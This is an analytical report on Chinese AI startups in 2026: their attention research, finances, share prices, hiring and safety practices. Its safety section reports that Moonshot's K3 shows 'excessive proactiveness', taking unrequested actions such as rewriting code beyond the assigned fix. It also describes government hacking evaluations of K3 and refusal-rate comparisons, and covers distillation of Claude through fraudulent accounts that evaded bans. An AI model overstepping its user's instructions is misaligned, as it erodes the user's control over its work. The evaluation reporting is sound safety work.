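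The small component still scans every earlier token, so its work quadruples when the text doubles in length. But it does so little computation for each token that the total falls sharply. In a test model with 109 billion parameters, the new method cut attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens. The model processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast, with about the same test results as full attention.

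MiniMax reports that, with a million tokens of context, M3 processes input 9 times as fast as M2 and generates output 15 times as fast. This comparison is a little artificial because M2 could take in only 192,000 tokens.

Sun, who had defended the return to full attention, helped develop the new method, as did Zhao Pengyu, the head of language-model research. The work cites MoBA among earlier methods of this kind. MiniMax took about a year and a half to move from one compute-saving form of attention to another, with a return to full attention in between, and some of the same people kept working on the problem. Its habit of testing against full attention probably made the second attempt better than the first.

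Such work is still needed. MiniMax's newest model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses 66 billion of them for each token and can read a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). MiniMax subtitled its announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints".

### StepFun's own design and Baichuan's borrowed models

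StepFun followed a similar line of research during its worst year. In December 2024 its researchers published a form of attention in which many query heads share a single set of keys and values, so the model stores much less about each earlier token. Seven months later StepFun used this design in Step-3. The company also worked out how to run attention and the experts on separate groups of chips, because the two need different amounts of memory and calculation. Both ideas make long answers cheaper to generate.

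During those months, StepFun closed no funding round, its consumer apps were failing, and employees were leaving. Its researchers still finished the work and put it into a model. As with MoBA, the research could lower the company's bills.

Baichuan gave up the chance to do this kind of research when it stopped training general-purpose models. It trained Baichuan-M1, its small medical model of January 2025, from scratch. For M2, released that August, it took an existing model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and trained it further on medical problems.

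This saved a great deal of money, and M2 did well. But Sun's team found that many of the ways a model looks things up form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. A company that starts from someone else's model therefore inherits most of them. It can still modify the model, as Moonshot did when it added MoBA to Llama, but the original developer has already chosen the pretraining data and basic design. Baichuan also depends on Alibaba and others to keep publishing good models. So far they have, and hospitals may not care who did the pretraining. Baichuan's own pretraining researchers lost the most, since the company no longer had work that used their main skills.

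### How MiniMax divides its computing power

Researchers need chips to test ideas for new kinds of models, and may have to wait if the company is using them for something else. Yan Junjie described MiniMax's priorities when the company presented its half-year results in August 2026. Text models came first and received about four times as much computing for training as video models, 第一财经 reports.

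The ratio excludes the chips that serve customers and does not separate experiments from training models for release. A team could use text's entire share for the next product and leave nothing for an idea like MiniMax Sparse Attention.

Yan said MiniMax adjusts the shares according to a model's stage of development, the needs of the business and the return it expects from additional computing. This is a reasonable way to divide a scarce resource, but it favours work whose benefits are easy to estimate. MoBA would have looked like a bad investment for most of its first year. Research that makes a model cheaper to run is easier to justify. Yan wanted M3.1 to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, and he planned to pass on the savings through lower prices.

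He also said that long-term success depends less on computing power than on defining the right problem and choosing an effective way to solve it. MiniMax was still trying to get more chips. It was adapting M3 and its video model H3 to Chinese-made chips and expected a large cluster of them to start running soon.

Yang Zhilin plans to rewrite much of the technology underneath Moonshot's models over two to three years. This is ambitious, since MoBA changed only one component and took 21 months, and it will need people who can work for a long time without a result. Moonshot's record with MoBA is a reason to take the plan seriously, but the plan may not survive a bad year, because Moonshot will also have to keep releasing competitive models.

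### Liang's account of working time at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because for most of its history it had no outside investors to satisfy. In a discussion with staff that Tencent's technology news service obtained and transcribed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he hoped "formal work" would take up no more than half of an employee's time, with the rest free for whatever they wanted to do. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) reports that he also said DeepSeek had no performance targets and generally no overtime. His reasons were that research needs a relaxed environment and that the company does very few things.

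Like DeepSeek, Moonshot has no formal targets. A DeepSeek researcher with a free half-day has the founder's permission to spend it on something that may lead nowhere. But Dan, at Moonshot, was learning to do three jobs at once and losing sleep over a training run. He may have been free to choose his hours, but he can't have had much time for other ideas.

Free time of this kind has probably helped DeepSeek. Liang told Lily Yu in 2024 that the memory-saving attention in DeepSeek-V2 began with one young researcher's personal interest, and that a team then needed several months to make it work.

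Still, the founder was expressing a hope for his own company, not reporting measured time. Employees might give a different figure, particularly in the weeks before a release. Trading profits from another business also paid for the arrangement, so the other startups could not simply have copied it. DeepSeek has since sought outside money too. If it keeps half of its researchers' time free after that, there will be less reason to blame investors for the lack of such time elsewhere.

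### What Moonshot and MiniMax hire for

Job advertisements also suggest what a company plans to work on. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses advertisements collected in June 2026 from six companies, including Moonshot and MiniMax but not StepFun or Baichuan.

Most of Moonshot's job postings were for work on improving language models or making products with them. It was hiring for coding agents, image and video generation, and speech, but had no postings in robotics or AI for science. MiniMax was hiring for image and video generation, speech, character chat and AI for science. Alibaba and ByteDance had openings in nearly all these fields, including robotics, and in wearable devices. Wu and colleagues think large companies can afford to take risks on a wider range of research, whereas startups have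 to concentrate on software.

This fits the history of MoBA and MiniMax Sparse Attention. Moonshot and MiniMax both continued difficult research on language models, but neither was advertising for people to start something as far from its products as a robot. MiniMax's interest in AI for science is a partial exception, though a job posting doesn't show how much computing the person hired will get.

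The postings are a rough guide in other ways too. The study found no coding jobs advertised at MiniMax, though the company presents coding as one of M3's main strengths. MiniMax presumably had enough programmers on that team already, or described the jobs in other words. A researcher who has worked on attention for three years would not appear in the data, because the company does not need to advertise that job.

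Both companies were also recruiting people to expand their computing power. Moonshot wanted staff to buy cloud services and data-centre capacity and run them together, and MiniMax wanted engineers to help build its own data centres. If these plans work, researchers may compete less with paying customers for chips.

The six Chinese companies also asked for less experience than their American competitors, an average of 1.6 years in their job postings compared with 5.5. Part of this gap comes from counting postings that give no minimum as zero. Among postings that give a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5. Hiring recent graduates is cheaper, and Moonshot's experience suggests that they can do excellent work. But few of them will have seen a research project fail twice and then succeed, so they depend on someone more senior to judge when a third attempt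 is worth the chips it would use.

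## Revenue, losses and stock-market pressure in 2026

Money was no longer the main problem for MiniMax and Moonshot in 2026. MiniMax raised about $2.6 billion from its January listing and a second fundraising in July, and Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May alone. Both also sold far more than a year earlier. But MiniMax's share price, which employees and competitors could now see, was more than 90% below its peak by late November. Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve all its customers, and was preparing to list at a valuation that was very high relative to its income.

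### Why MiniMax's loss both shrank and doubled

On August 26 MiniMax published its first half-year results since listing. Revenue for the six months to June was $117 million, up 283% from a year earlier and more than the $79 million for all of 2025. Research and development cost $297 million, also more than in all of 2025.

*MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (Yicai Global, 2026) leads with the net loss, which fell 11%. MiniMax's adjusted loss, which excludes certain items, rose 111%. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜) gives the figures that connect the two. The third row below is what remains after subtracting the others.

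| $ million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| of which: change in the value of investors' shares | 253.9 | 31.0 |
| of which: share-based pay and listing costs | 9.6 | 33.9 |
| Adjusted loss | 138.7 | 293.0 |

Before the listing, MiniMax's investors held preferred shares that they could, in some circumstances, ask the company to buy back. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt. If a startup sells them for $100 million and they are worth $300 million a year later, it records a $200 million loss without paying out any cash. MiniMax's losses in early 2025 looked so large partly because investors valued the company more highly.

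When MiniMax listed on January 9, these shares became ordinary shares and a debt of $3.6 billion disappeared from its accounts. The paper loss stopped after the first few days of the year, while research spending kept growing. The adjusted loss therefore better reflects what it cost to run MiniMax. It slightly understates that cost because it leaves out share-based pay, which is a real cost to the other shareholders. With share-based pay and the listing costs included, the loss still more than doubled.

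MiniMax's cash and similar assets rose from $1.05 billion to $1.32 billion in the half-year, but its listing brought in about $590 million. Without that money, the total would have fallen by roughly $310 million, even though MiniMax borrowed $98 million more from banks and owed its suppliers $112 million more than in December.

### From chat apps to selling tokens

Consumer products such as Talkie and the Hailuo video generator still provided 67% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Huxiu noted in June 2026 that their growth had slowed from 181% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 82% in the fourth. MiniMax had also dropped its 29-yuan monthly plan, making 49 yuan the lowest price, which some users saw as a disguised price increase. Huxiu concluded that MiniMax urgently needed to find business customers.

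MiniMax's API and other business services earned $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, eight times as much as a year earlier, and made up 63% of revenue. Revenue from consumer products doubled to $42.6 million. The business total also includes individuals who pay for MiniMax's models, many of them presumably programmers, so the change in the revenue mix was partly from one kind of consumer to another.

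These customers were less profitable than the few MiniMax had in 2024, when its business services had a gross margin of 63.2%. In the first half of 2026, the company's overall margin was 17.9%. If the consumer products broke even, the margin on business services was about 28%. MiniMax had grown by selling very large numbers of cheap tokens, each of which added to its costs.

MiniMax cut prices again on October 19, when it released M3.1 Flash. 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) lists the price as 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens, a little under half of M3's lower rate. MiniMax said the total cost of use was 70% lower. A customer who switched and saved that much would have to use more than three times as many tokens for MiniMax to earn as much as before.

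### What annual recurring revenue leaves out

Yan Junjie told investors in August that MiniMax's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $800 million. ARR scales current income from subscriptions and usage, often for a single month, up to a full year. Yicai Global points out that it is a projection, not booked income.

An ARR of $800 million means about $67 million a month, while booked revenue in the first half averaged $19 million a month. Rapid growth probably explains most of the gap, since a six-month average understates June revenue. If revenue stayed at the August level, MiniMax would book about $400 million in the second half. The annual accounts will show whether it did, but the October price cut makes that less certain because customers who pay by the token have not committed to future spending.

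Yan also said business customers provided about 80% of ARR in the first half, up from around 30% a year earlier. Their share of booked revenue was 63%. ARR gives more weight to the latest months, so the fastest-growing part of the company makes up a larger share of ARR than of booked revenue.

Moonshot's figures need more caution because it publishes no accounts. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's ARR passed $100 million early in 2026 and reached $300 million in June. An analysis on 华尔街见闻 that summer put it only a little above $200 million. ARR is an annualised rate, so even if the higher figure is right, Moonshot earned less than $300 million in those six months. If ARR stayed at $100 million until the end of March and then rose steadily, Moonshot would have booked about $75 million in revenue for the half-year. If it rose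 steadily from January, the total would have been about $100 million, somewhat less than MiniMax's.

### MiniMax's share price

MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 (about $21) each. 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026) reports that the price more than doubled on the first day of trading. Investors preferred MiniMax to Z.ai, which had listed at about the same time, because more of its revenue came from abroad, according to 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026).

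| Date in 2026 | Price in HK$ | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | 345 | End of the first day |
| March 18 | 1,330 | Highest price |
| June 8 | 508 | One week after the release of M3 |
| July 13 | 222.60 | Third trading day after the lock-up ended |
| August 27 | 314 | Morning after the half-year results |
| October 22 | 160.70 | Close below the issue price |
| November 23 | 97.40 | Morning of a record low |
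| December 4 | 155.40 | Day after the release of M4 |

MiniMax's peak share price was not a very reliable measure of the company's value. Huxiu estimates that only about 5% of the shares could be traded before July, so a few eager buyers could raise the whole company's valuation. Most other shareholders had agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for six months.

MiniMax's lock-up ended on July 9, freeing 146 million shares, 46% of the company. The price fell 18% that day and almost 40% over three trading days. 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the early and cornerstone investors had said they would keep their shares, and most may have done so. On the first day, net sales by the five brokers that sold the most came to about 4 million shares, under 3% of those released, but demand was too weak to absorb even that many.

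Mainland Chinese investors might have bought some of the shares, but they could not yet do so through Stock Connect, the scheme that links the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. Z.ai had joined in June, but MiniMax had to wait until August 6 because Hong Kong imposes extra conditions on companies whose founders have additional votes. Yan's extra votes protected his control of the company, but they also kept out a large group of buyers when it most needed them. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 23% on the day it joined.

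The fall also had more ordinary causes. The shares dropped by 16% on June 1, the day MiniMax released M3, and fell again when it halved M3's price later that month. 凤凰网 attributes the fall to cheap new models from Chinese competitors, large price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and high costs. Z.ai had also fallen 85% from its own peak by October 22, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). Much of MiniMax's decline therefore had little to do with its own actions. 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026) reported a record low for MiniMax on November 23, just after Oracle and Meta had fallen sharply in New York.

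### Raising money at a lower price

MiniMax went back to investors for more money on July 10, the day after the lock-up ended. It sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each and issued HK$6.5 billion in bonds, raising about $2 billion in total after costs. It had already spent 77% of the money from its listing that was set aside for computing infrastructure and model research, because it was building the infrastructure faster than planned.

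The share sale raised HK$9.5 billion and increased the number of MiniMax shares by 11%. Raising the same amount would have required an increase of about 2% at the March peak and 31% at the November low. When the share price falls, the company has to issue more shares to buy the same chips, which further reduces the stakes of existing shareholders, including staff. Investors who bought in the sale at HK$268 were down 17% by the end of the next trading day.

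The bonds pay no interest and are due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, but on December 4 the shares were worth less than half that. Unless the price recovers to above HK$335, holders will have no financial reason to convert, and MiniMax will have to repay about $830 million in cash or borrow it again.

MiniMax can probably afford its current losses. Its cash at the end of June plus the new money came to about $3.3 billion, and its adjusted loss was running at just under $600 million a year. Even after repaying the bonds, it would have enough for about four years at that rate. This estimate is generous because spending was still growing and the adjusted loss excludes part of the upfront cost of new equipment. Still, MiniMax has much more time than most startups, and the pressure from its share price does not mean it is in danger of closing.

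### Yan's memo and pay in shares

Yan wrote to MiniMax's employees on the day the company announced the fundraising. Shen, who saw the memo, reports that Yan promised to take no salary "until the day we achieve AGI". In the memo, he also pledged 4% of the company's shares to staff and 1% to open-source developers. He dismissed the market's movements as "external noise".

Giving up his salary cost Yan little compared with his shares, which were worth about $2.7 billion at HK$268 each. The pledges were more significant, at about a fifth of his holding. They did not dilute other shareholders, because the shares already existed.

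At HK$268 a share, the staff's 4% was worth about $430 million, or just over $1 million for each of the 415 people MiniMax employed at the end of 2025. That average had fallen to about $375,000 by November 23, then rose to about $600,000 after M4's release. Yan will not divide the shares equally, and MiniMax has probably hired more people since the end of 2025. Still, the pledge could clearly change an employee's life, and the average moved by hundreds of thousands of dollars within five months.

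MiniMax also gives employees newly issued shares. Its monthly return to the stock exchange for September lists 3.2 million shares under the staff plan, worth about $64 million at the December price, or three-quarters of what MiniMax spent on staff in 2025.

Pay in shares saves cash and gives people a reason to stay, but it works less well when the price depends on lock-ups, exchange rules and Oracle's fortunes, which a researcher in Shanghai can't influence. Someone who received shares worth 1 million yuan at the March peak had about 117,000 yuan left on December 4, and a competitor could easily make up the difference. Employees who joined before 2024 are much better off, because the company is still worth almost three times as much as in March 2024.

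### M3, M4 and five months of reorganisation

Hong Kong requires companies like MiniMax to publish results only twice a year, but investors judged its models within hours. MiniMax released M3 on June 1 and its next text model, M3.1 Flash, on October 19. When the shares fell below their issue price three days later, Caixin wrote that MiniMax had not released a highly capable model for a long time, though M3 was less than five months old. Moonshot's engineers had needed 21 months to get MoBA working, which would have been a very long wait for shareholders.

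At an event for business partners on December 6, Yan spoke openly about M3's failure. He said only one department had been working on large models at the time, when the whole company should have been. According to 第一财经, he said MiniMax had since reorganised and had spent five months working internally only on making its models more intelligent.

That puts the start of the reorganisation in early July, around the time of the lock-up and the memo. Yan did not link the reorganisation to either. When asked about the share price, he said he could not control it and could only make good products. But M3's poor reception had helped bring the price down, so he had at least two reasons to act. His description also oversimplifies, because in those five months MiniMax released a video generator, H3, and a text model whose main attraction was its price.

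Work on the larger model, M4, began before the July crisis. Yan said MiniMax started designing it a year earlier, when the company lacked the chips, architecture, training data and a large enough system for reinforcement learning. It rebuilt 80% of its infrastructure while developing the model. 第一财经 reports that in the last two months before release, the team used more than 10,000 chips to run 30 to 40 training runs or experiments at a time. The researchers involved probably had a better year than one would guess from the share price. Employees who worked on chat apps or video may have found it harder, since the company had just told them that other work mattered more.

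M4's pretraining was largely finished by early October, so MiniMax's staff knew a much larger model was coming when M3.1 Flash disappointed investors. They watched the share price fall another 40% before they could show M4 to anyone.

MiniMax released M4 on December 3. Its shares rose by more than 40% at one point the next day, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), before giving up some of the gain. M4 costs 5 yuan per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens, five times M3.1 Flash's prices and more than twice M3's lower rate. After a year of price cuts, the company evidently thought people would pay more for the new model.

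A jump of this size after a release rewards the people who built the model, but it could also lead a company to time its releases for investors or favour improvements that show up in well-known tests. There is no evidence that MiniMax did so with M4. Yan told the audience that the company internally scored M4 only 50 out of 100, and that he wanted to raise reinforcement learning's share of its computing from 20% to 50% for the next version.

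### K3 and Moonshot's shortage of chips

Moonshot began selling K3 in July 2026 at about the price of Anthropic's Sonnet, according to the Chinese news service 财联社. The news service ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The price was high for a Chinese model, and two years earlier hardly anyone had paid for Kimi.

Customers accepted the price so readily that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions. Unlike API customers, subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they use the model, within certain limits. New subscribers are therefore the easiest customers to turn away when chips are scarce, especially those who plan to run coding agents all day.

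The shortage meant Moonshot had to choose between using chips to serve K3, which earns money now, and using them to train K3's successor. It had not faced this choice when it was short of users. Its staff had once needed to persuade people to try Kimi, and now they needed to find enough machines for the people who already wanted it.

### Moonshot's valuation and its plan to list

Investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, $16 billion early in 2026 and over $30 billion in July. By early October it had completed its last private round at a $50 billion valuation, according to 香港商報's *月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資 估值500億美元 擬明年首季來港上市* (2026). In May, it had raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong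 Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

The final valuation is 167 times Moonshot's June ARR. 财联社 says ARR grew several times over after K3's release. If it tripled to $900 million, the valuation would still be about 56 times ARR. MiniMax's market value on December 4 was about $7 billion, less than nine times the ARR it had reported in August. Moonshot had the stronger model for most of this period and could charge more for it, which may justify part of the difference. But MiniMax was also worth more than $50 billion at its March peak.

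A private company's valuation changes only when it raises money, and Moonshot's employees have so far seen theirs rise each time. They have also had little chance to learn what ordinary investors would pay for their shares.

Moonshot's statements about listing have changed with its circumstances. In a letter dated December 31, 2025, it told staff it was in no hurry to list. In July 2026, with ARR at $300 million, it decided the time was right and sent all its shareholders a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited by the Hong Kong Economic Journal. On August 3 it denied that it would apply that month, 香港商報 reported. On September 2 the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had applied confidentially. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) dates the application to that week, so the August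 denial may have been accurate, though only by a day or two.

Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, which lets the exchange examine its accounts before the public can see them. It first had to dismantle its overseas holding company to satisfy new Chinese rules, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. StepFun made the same change before its listing stalled, and the change complicated former employees' stock options. Moonshot's employees also hold shares, so they have good reason to ask how their rights will carry over.

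Moonshot hopes to raise about $3 billion. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reports that the company is aiming for an IPO in the first quarter of 2027. If its early investors accept the same six-month lock-up as MiniMax's, they will be free to sell between July and September 2027.

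## How the startups treat safety and caution

MiniMax and Moonshot each raised more than $2 billion in the first seven months of 2026. If startups neglect safety because they are fighting to survive, these two should have become more careful after raising this money. Safety work includes testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or cause other serious harm, training it to refuse requests for such help, and sometimes delaying a release. This work takes people and time away from the next model, and few customers pay extra for it.

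### Who signed the safety commitments

MiniMax is the only one of the four startups on the UK government's list of companies that have signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AI companies first agreed to these voluntary commitments at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. Signers promise to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess their models' risks and when they might decide not to deploy a model, according to MLex (2025). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, when the British government last updated its list. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan are not on it.

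China has a similar set of promises. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that December. The 17 first signers included MiniMax, under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu. The other three startups were not among them, although Megvii, co-founded by StepFun's later chairman Yin Qi, was.

Signers of the Chinese commitments promise to put someone in charge of safety, have experts try to make each model misbehave before release, and tell the public about risks. They also promise "appropriate" measures when they publish a model's weights. But each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk, and the text does not require any of them to withhold a model. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added promises to guard against misuse in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally. A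 state research institute planned to follow up with disclosures and tests.

| Company | Source of money around the end of 2024 | Seoul commitments | First signers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Profits from other businesses | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Trading profits of its founder's fund | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | Repeated funding rounds | Yes | Yes |
| 01.AI | Investors; soon gave up training large models | Yes | Yes |
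| MiniMax | About $850 million in hand | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Several billion yuan in hand | No | No |
| StepFun | Several hundred million dollars of new investment | No | No |
| Baichuan | 5 billion yuan raised in July 2024 | No | No |

The companies' finances do not explain which of them signed. 01.AI signed both sets of promises although it was about to retreat from large models, while Moonshot, with far better prospects, signed neither. MiniMax may have signed because of its foreign business. Its app Talkie already had a large audience abroad, so appearing on a British government list alongside Google and OpenAI was useful to the company.

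Signing also takes very little effort, so it is weak evidence of caution. The tests a company runs and the information it publishes when it releases a strong model are better evidence, and Moonshot's K3 is the best-documented case among the four startups.

### What Moonshot published about K3

Moonshot AI's launch post for K3, published on July 16, 2026, described the model's programming, research and chip-design abilities at length but reported no safety tests. The post did warn of "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot had trained K3 mainly for long, difficult tasks, and the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction. For example, someone who asks it to repair one failing test might find that it has also rewritten other parts of the program. Moonshot advised customers who need firm limits to state them in the model's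 instructions.

The warning is candid and useful, but it leaves customers to deal with a problem that Moonshot's training created. It also omits how often K3 oversteps, so a company deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would have to measure that itself.

The download page for K3 lists results on 45 benchmarks, none of them a safety test. Study notes on Moonshot AI's 47-page technical report mention a cyber-capability evaluation, but do not make clear who carried it out.

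One footnote on the download page concerns safety indirectly. Moonshot AI tested K3 and its competitors on 80 programming tasks of its own, some related to cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one, and 13 others triggered its fallback, which passes sensitive requests to a weaker model. Moonshot fairly reported these numbers because the refusals and fallbacks may have lowered its competitors' scores, but it gave no such numbers for K3.

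The footnote also shows what caution costs in a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 and K3 scored 72.9. If the ten refused tasks counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the other 70 was:

64.8 × 80 / 70 = 74.1

That would put it slightly ahead of K3. The calculation is rough, because K3 might also have done better without those ten tasks. But even a well-funded startup has a reason not to add refusals if it depends on developers choosing its model from a ranking.

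### The tests before K3's weights came out

During the eleven days between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights, Moonshot could still have changed the model, blocked an abusive customer or postponed the release.

Two government bodies tested Kimi K3 in the interval. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* on July 20 that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public. Three days later, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a smaller set of results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They tested only the model's hacking ability and limited the tests further because of how Moonshot hosted it.

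In one of the tests, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking) reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

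K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

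The other test, ExploitBench, measured how far K3 could get towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3 was therefore well behind the best American models in hacking skill, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. A criminal with little skill might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

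Moonshot released the weights on July 27 as planned, as Willison noted that day. K3 could not do the worst things the institutes tested for, so the results did not necessarily call for a delay. But four days would have left Moonshot very little time to add safeguards and test them again. The institutes also had not examined biological or chemical weapons.

Once K3's weights were out, the security company Irregular could run the model on its own machines. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model Irregular had seen do so. In open-ended research on real software, K3 made progress but produced no confirmed attack. It was much better than GLM-5.2 at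 recovering from a failed approach, which matters a great deal in an attack that takes hours.

### Why publishing weights is harder to undo

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats unsupervised use and modification as the central concern about open models. A user with some technical skill can also train away an open model's refusals, so they are a much weaker safeguard than in a closed model.

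Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 in two set-ups and got different results. The first was Moonshot's own service, with the model's reasoning and the provider's filter turned on. The second was an outside company running the official weights with reasoning turned off and no filter. Agarwal changed the host, the reasoning and the filter together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. Still, anyone who adopts K3 because of a safety score should check that the score comes from the set-up they plan to use.

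Renting the servers needed to run K3 privately costs about $1,150 a day. That is too expensive for casual users but would be a small expense for a criminal group planning to extort a large company. Smaller open models cost less to run.

Open models also follow closed ones quickly. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, Clark reports. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI warned that the smaller gap does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 failed to reach the last stage of ExploitBench, which suggests that open models had not yet matched those jumps in July.

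Open release also has safety advantages. Irregular could run K3 without Moonshot's permission, and outsiders can keep checking a published model for years, even if its maker loses interest. These are good reasons to publish a model that cannot do much harm, but they become less convincing as the model gets better at hacking, because nobody can recall every copy of published weights if outsiders find a dangerous ability in them.

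Moonshot reported weakening the skill itself in K3.1 Pro that autumn, which should give more protection than teaching the model to refuse. An attacker may be able to train the skill back in, but that takes more expertise and better data than removing a refusal.

### MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan

Government testers seem to choose the strongest Chinese model at the time, which has often been Moonshot's but never StepFun's or Baichuan's. The Future of Life Institute (2025) grades AI companies on safety, and its late 2025 index covered DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba but none of the four startups. A smaller company can therefore release a model with much less outside attention.

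There are some figures on how often MiniMax's models refuse requests. RefusalBench, a public leaderboard from appliedscientific, gives these overall rates:

| Model | Company | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 66% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 22% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 9% |
| Qwen3 Next | Alibaba | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 0% |
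| Nova Pro | Amazon | 0% |

A high refusal rate is not always good, because a model that refuses harmless questions also gets one. MiniMax's increase from M2.7 to M3 may not be real, since M3's score comes from a later version of the leaderboard, apparently with different judges. The difference between Moonshot and MiniMax is harder to dismiss. K2.6 refused almost everything on this test, so Moonshot clearly knew how to make a model refuse. K3 then tried to carry out attacks for the government testers, perhaps because Moonshot had changed its approach, or because a model that refuses a request in a chat may still comply when it is one step of a long task.

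M3's licence bans military and harmful uses. The ban gives MiniMax grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but would hardly deter a criminal.

StepFun's models can operate phone apps, so its more immediate risk is that a wrong tap could send a private message or a payment. Phone makers that buy the models provide a second check, but StepFun alone decides what the model is allowed to access on its own STEPX phone.

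Baichuan's main danger is wrong medical advice. M4's hallucination rate of 3.3% sounds low, but if the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 20 statements contains at least one is:

1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 49%

At M3 Plus's lower rate, the chance is 41%. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would lower both figures. Many errors will also be harmless, but a wrong publication date counts the same as a wrong dose in these rates. The difference matters most for Baixiaoyi, the app for home use, because a parent may miss a dangerous mistake that a doctor in one of Baichuan's hospital trials can catch.

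Baichuan at least has a strong commercial reason to reduce errors, because hospitals will not pay for a model their doctors distrust. Moonshot, by contrast, might have to refuse some paying customers if it improved its safeguards against hacking.

### Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot and MiniMax

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation of its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). Distillation is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Companies commonly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid the distillation it alleged, and it does not sell Claude in China.

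According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies reached Claude through resellers that spread requests across many accounts, so when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

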